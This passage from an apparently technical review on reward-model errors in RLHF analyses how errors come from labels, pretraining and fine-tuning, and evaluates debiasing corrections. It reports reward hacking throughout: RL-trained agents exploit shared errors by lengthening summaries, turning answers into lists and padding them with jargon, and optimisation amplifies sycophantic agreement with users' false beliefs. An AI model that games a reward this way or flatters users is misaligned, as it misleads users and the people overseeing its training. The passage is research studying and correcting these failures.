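A more informative test is to have one model pick the best response and the others score it. The table shows how much higher the picked response scored than an average one when the model chose from 64 summaries or 32 chatbot responses.

| Task and model size | Score from the model that picked it | Scores from models with the same pretraining | Scores from models with other pretrainings |
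|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Responses, 220 million | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Responses, 770 million | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Responses, 3 billion | 1.71 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

A model tends to overrate the response it picks, because a chance error in a response's favour makes that response more likely to be picked. Models from the same pretraining run reproduce 89% to 94% of the apparent gain, while models from other runs reproduce only 74% to 81%. If errors came only from fine-tuning, both groups would give the same scores. Models from the same pretraining run must therefore share some errors, which lead them to overrate each other's choices.

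These figures give rough shares of the variance in scores if each score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: one common to all 25 models, one common to models from the same pretraining run, and one specific to a single fine-tuning run. Picking the highest score raises each part in proportion to its variance. For 3-billion-parameter models scoring summaries, 76% of the variance is then common to all the models, 13% comes from the pretraining run and 11% from fine-tuning. For chatbot responses, the shares are 81%, 8% and 11%.

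With 220 million parameters, the pretraining run's share was 15% for summaries and 14% for responses, and fine-tuning's was 6% and 8%. The larger models still disagreed, although more of the disagreement came from fine-tuning. The common part includes both real quality and every error that all 25 models share, and this test can't separate the two.

Reinforcement learning increases the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained agents to write Reddit summaries and regularly used the reward models to rank the agents' latest summaries. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

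### Why identical labels give different rewards

Several rewards can fit the labels equally well, as in the earlier gripper example, and the relative sizes of the features then determine which one the predictor learns. Pretraining with a different seed can change those sizes, and therefore the reward learned from the same labels.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this ambiguity can remain however many comparisons people make. Eisenstein and colleagues found large disagreements when they used thousands of labels, but did not test fewer.

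Fine-tuning adds randomness of its own, even when the encoder is frozen. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained on one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same preference data. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, or a typical spread of about 2 points. Part of this spread may be harmless, because the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided the arbitrary zero point by adding a term that keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

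Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors that the models don't share, so it gives further evidence about where errors come from. Eisenstein and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then had a larger T5 reward model compare each choice with an ordinary summary. The larger model preferred the choice of a single model 85.3% of the time, the choice of five averaged models fine-tuned from one pretrained model 87.3% of the time, and the choice of five averaged models from different pretraining runs 90.0% of the time.

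The difference was larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest models. With a weak KL penalty, chatbot responses ended with an average score of −0.35 after training on a single reward model, 0.04 after training on the average of several reward models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run, and 1.22 when the averaged models came from different pretraining runs. Many of the errors that agents exploited in this setting must therefore have been specific to one pretraining run.

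### Errors that survived a change of seed

Averaging didn't remove every error. Eisenstein and colleagues examined agents trained with the 770-million-parameter reward models and found several habits that the average of five pretrainings still rewarded:

- Reddit summaries became about twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and contained only slightly more copying.
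- About half of the chatbot's responses became lists. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

These habits probably have different causes. The news summaries reflect what the reward measured, since a summary that states less is less likely to contradict the article. More labels for consistency alone would not correct this, but labels for completeness could. The longer Reddit summaries reflect a slight preference for length in the labels, which the agent greatly exaggerated.

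The increase in lists is harder to explain, because the labels show no overall preference for them. Only three of the five individual reward models led to the increase, so the pretraining run had some influence here too. The reward models may have associated lists with something else that people liked, or the shared pretraining text may have given lists features similar to those of good answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

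The evaluation may have missed some shared errors because the larger T5 model used for it had been trained on the same labels as the reward models. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those labels, they found more cases in which heavy optimisation made responses worse.

### Labels, common pretraining data or the individual run

A reward error can thus come from the labels, from pretraining data that all the models share, or from one particular run. Each comparison below changes only one thing.

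| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in errors points to |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining seed | Labels, text collection and architecture | The individual run |
| The preference labels | The base model | The labels |
| The base model | The labels | Pretraining data, architecture or earlier tuning |

The differences between model families in agency and communion words come from the last comparison, which is the least precise. Repeating the T5 experiment with several text collections instead of several seeds would isolate the effect of pretraining data, but nobody has done this yet.

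Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found an error that varies with the training labels. They added short prefixes such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to responses and measured how the scores changed in reward models built on seven base models. One set of experiments took its labels from Reddit upvotes. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice preferred a response with the woman prefix to the same response with no prefix 98.8% of the time. Adding that prefix only to the worse response lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

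Before reward training, the base models favoured different prefixes. Flan-T5, for example, favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon favoured the reverse. After training on Reddit labels, nearly all of them favoured the woman prefix over the man prefix and "I am black." over the other racial prefixes. After training on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written responses, the models instead favoured text without a prefix over text with either gender prefix. The direction of these preferences changed with the dataset and hardly depended on the base model, so the preferences probably came from the labels.

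*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports contrary evidence from ordinary language models. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently depending on whether a prompt gives a treatment's survival rate or its death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and the researchers found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral. However, the grouping by pretraining was loose, since the average distance between two models' bias scores was 1.18 with the same pretraining and 1.33 with different pretraining.

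The two results are compatible if fine-tuning overwrites a tendency only when the fine-tuning data consistently favour something else. The Reddit votes seem to have contained a pattern that affected the prefixes, whereas general instructions have little to do with most cognitive biases. This explanation would also fit the slow narrowing of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but no one has tested it directly.

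### How a weak preference in the labels becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced several biases to the Skywork preference data. They studied four reward models trained on these data, two built on Gemma and two on Llama. For each bias, they rewrote responses to 100 questions so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, such as length or technical jargon, and asked people which version they preferred. The reward models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They favoured the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

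In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it, and the list 65.5% of the time when only one response was a list. The preference for jargon may arise because experts use more of it and also tend to give better answers. The training labels don't separate jargon from expertise. In the rewritten pairs, which do separate them, people mostly disliked jargon.

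Even a slight preference for jargon can have a large effect. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 54.4% preference is a score difference of only $\log(0.544/0.456)$, or 0.18. But if two responses differ in nothing else, a reward model with this difference always scores the one with jargon higher, so an agent can gain an extra 0.18 on every response by using jargon. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models exploit besides jargon and length, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

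Labels can introduce flattery in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed labellers who tend to prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief. If labellers choose the agreeing response over each correcting one 60% of the time, the learned reward favours agreement by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Adding more labels, however many, only makes this estimate more precise.

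Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing responses scored higher on average than correcting ones. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This confirms that optimisation amplifies the error, but they did not have the labellers' judgments on the same prompts, so the test doesn't establish that labellers caused the error.

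When a language model supplies the labels, its pretraining can affect them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that is a weighted sum of named criteria, fitted to a Gemma model's preferences. The fitted weight on flattery was positive, even though Gemma had judged the responses by Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, which discourage flattery.

### Corrections that need few labels

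Because the weights in that reward have names, a developer can change the flattery weight without collecting any labels. Increasing the penalty on flattery made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user had said they liked it. The ratings also became less dependent on this for types of text absent from training.

Kumar and colleagues made three copies of every labeled comparison, added random prefixes to the responses, and kept the original labels. The prefixes then carried no information about which response was better, and after retraining they affected accuracy much less. Training with gender prefixes also reduced the effect of racial prefixes.

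Bharadwaj and colleagues made 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each bias by having GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to a response that people had rejected. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced disagreement with people by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length, it fell by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point reduction to an 11-point increase. For lists and flattery, disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points, which could also be due to chance. As in the PreferenceHack pairs, the unwanted feature always appears in the rejected response, so a model may learn to penalise it even where it is useful.

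This overcorrection affects some released reward models. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on correct mathematics answers in two versions, one of about 170 words and one of about 480. An older model scored the correct answer above a wrong one far more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the labels to prevent a preference for length, did so more often when it was short, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

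The same correction can also help with one base model and do harm with another. Fein and colleagues removed directions from the features to correct how models treat stated confidence. In the Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation between the confidence the model favoured and whether it knew the answer more than doubled, to 0.39. In the Llama-based one, the correlation fell by more than half, to 0.13, although removing only half of each direction left it unchanged.

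Correcting one bias can also shift an agent towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward minus a penalty for length. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without shifting the model towards another. They recommend optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.
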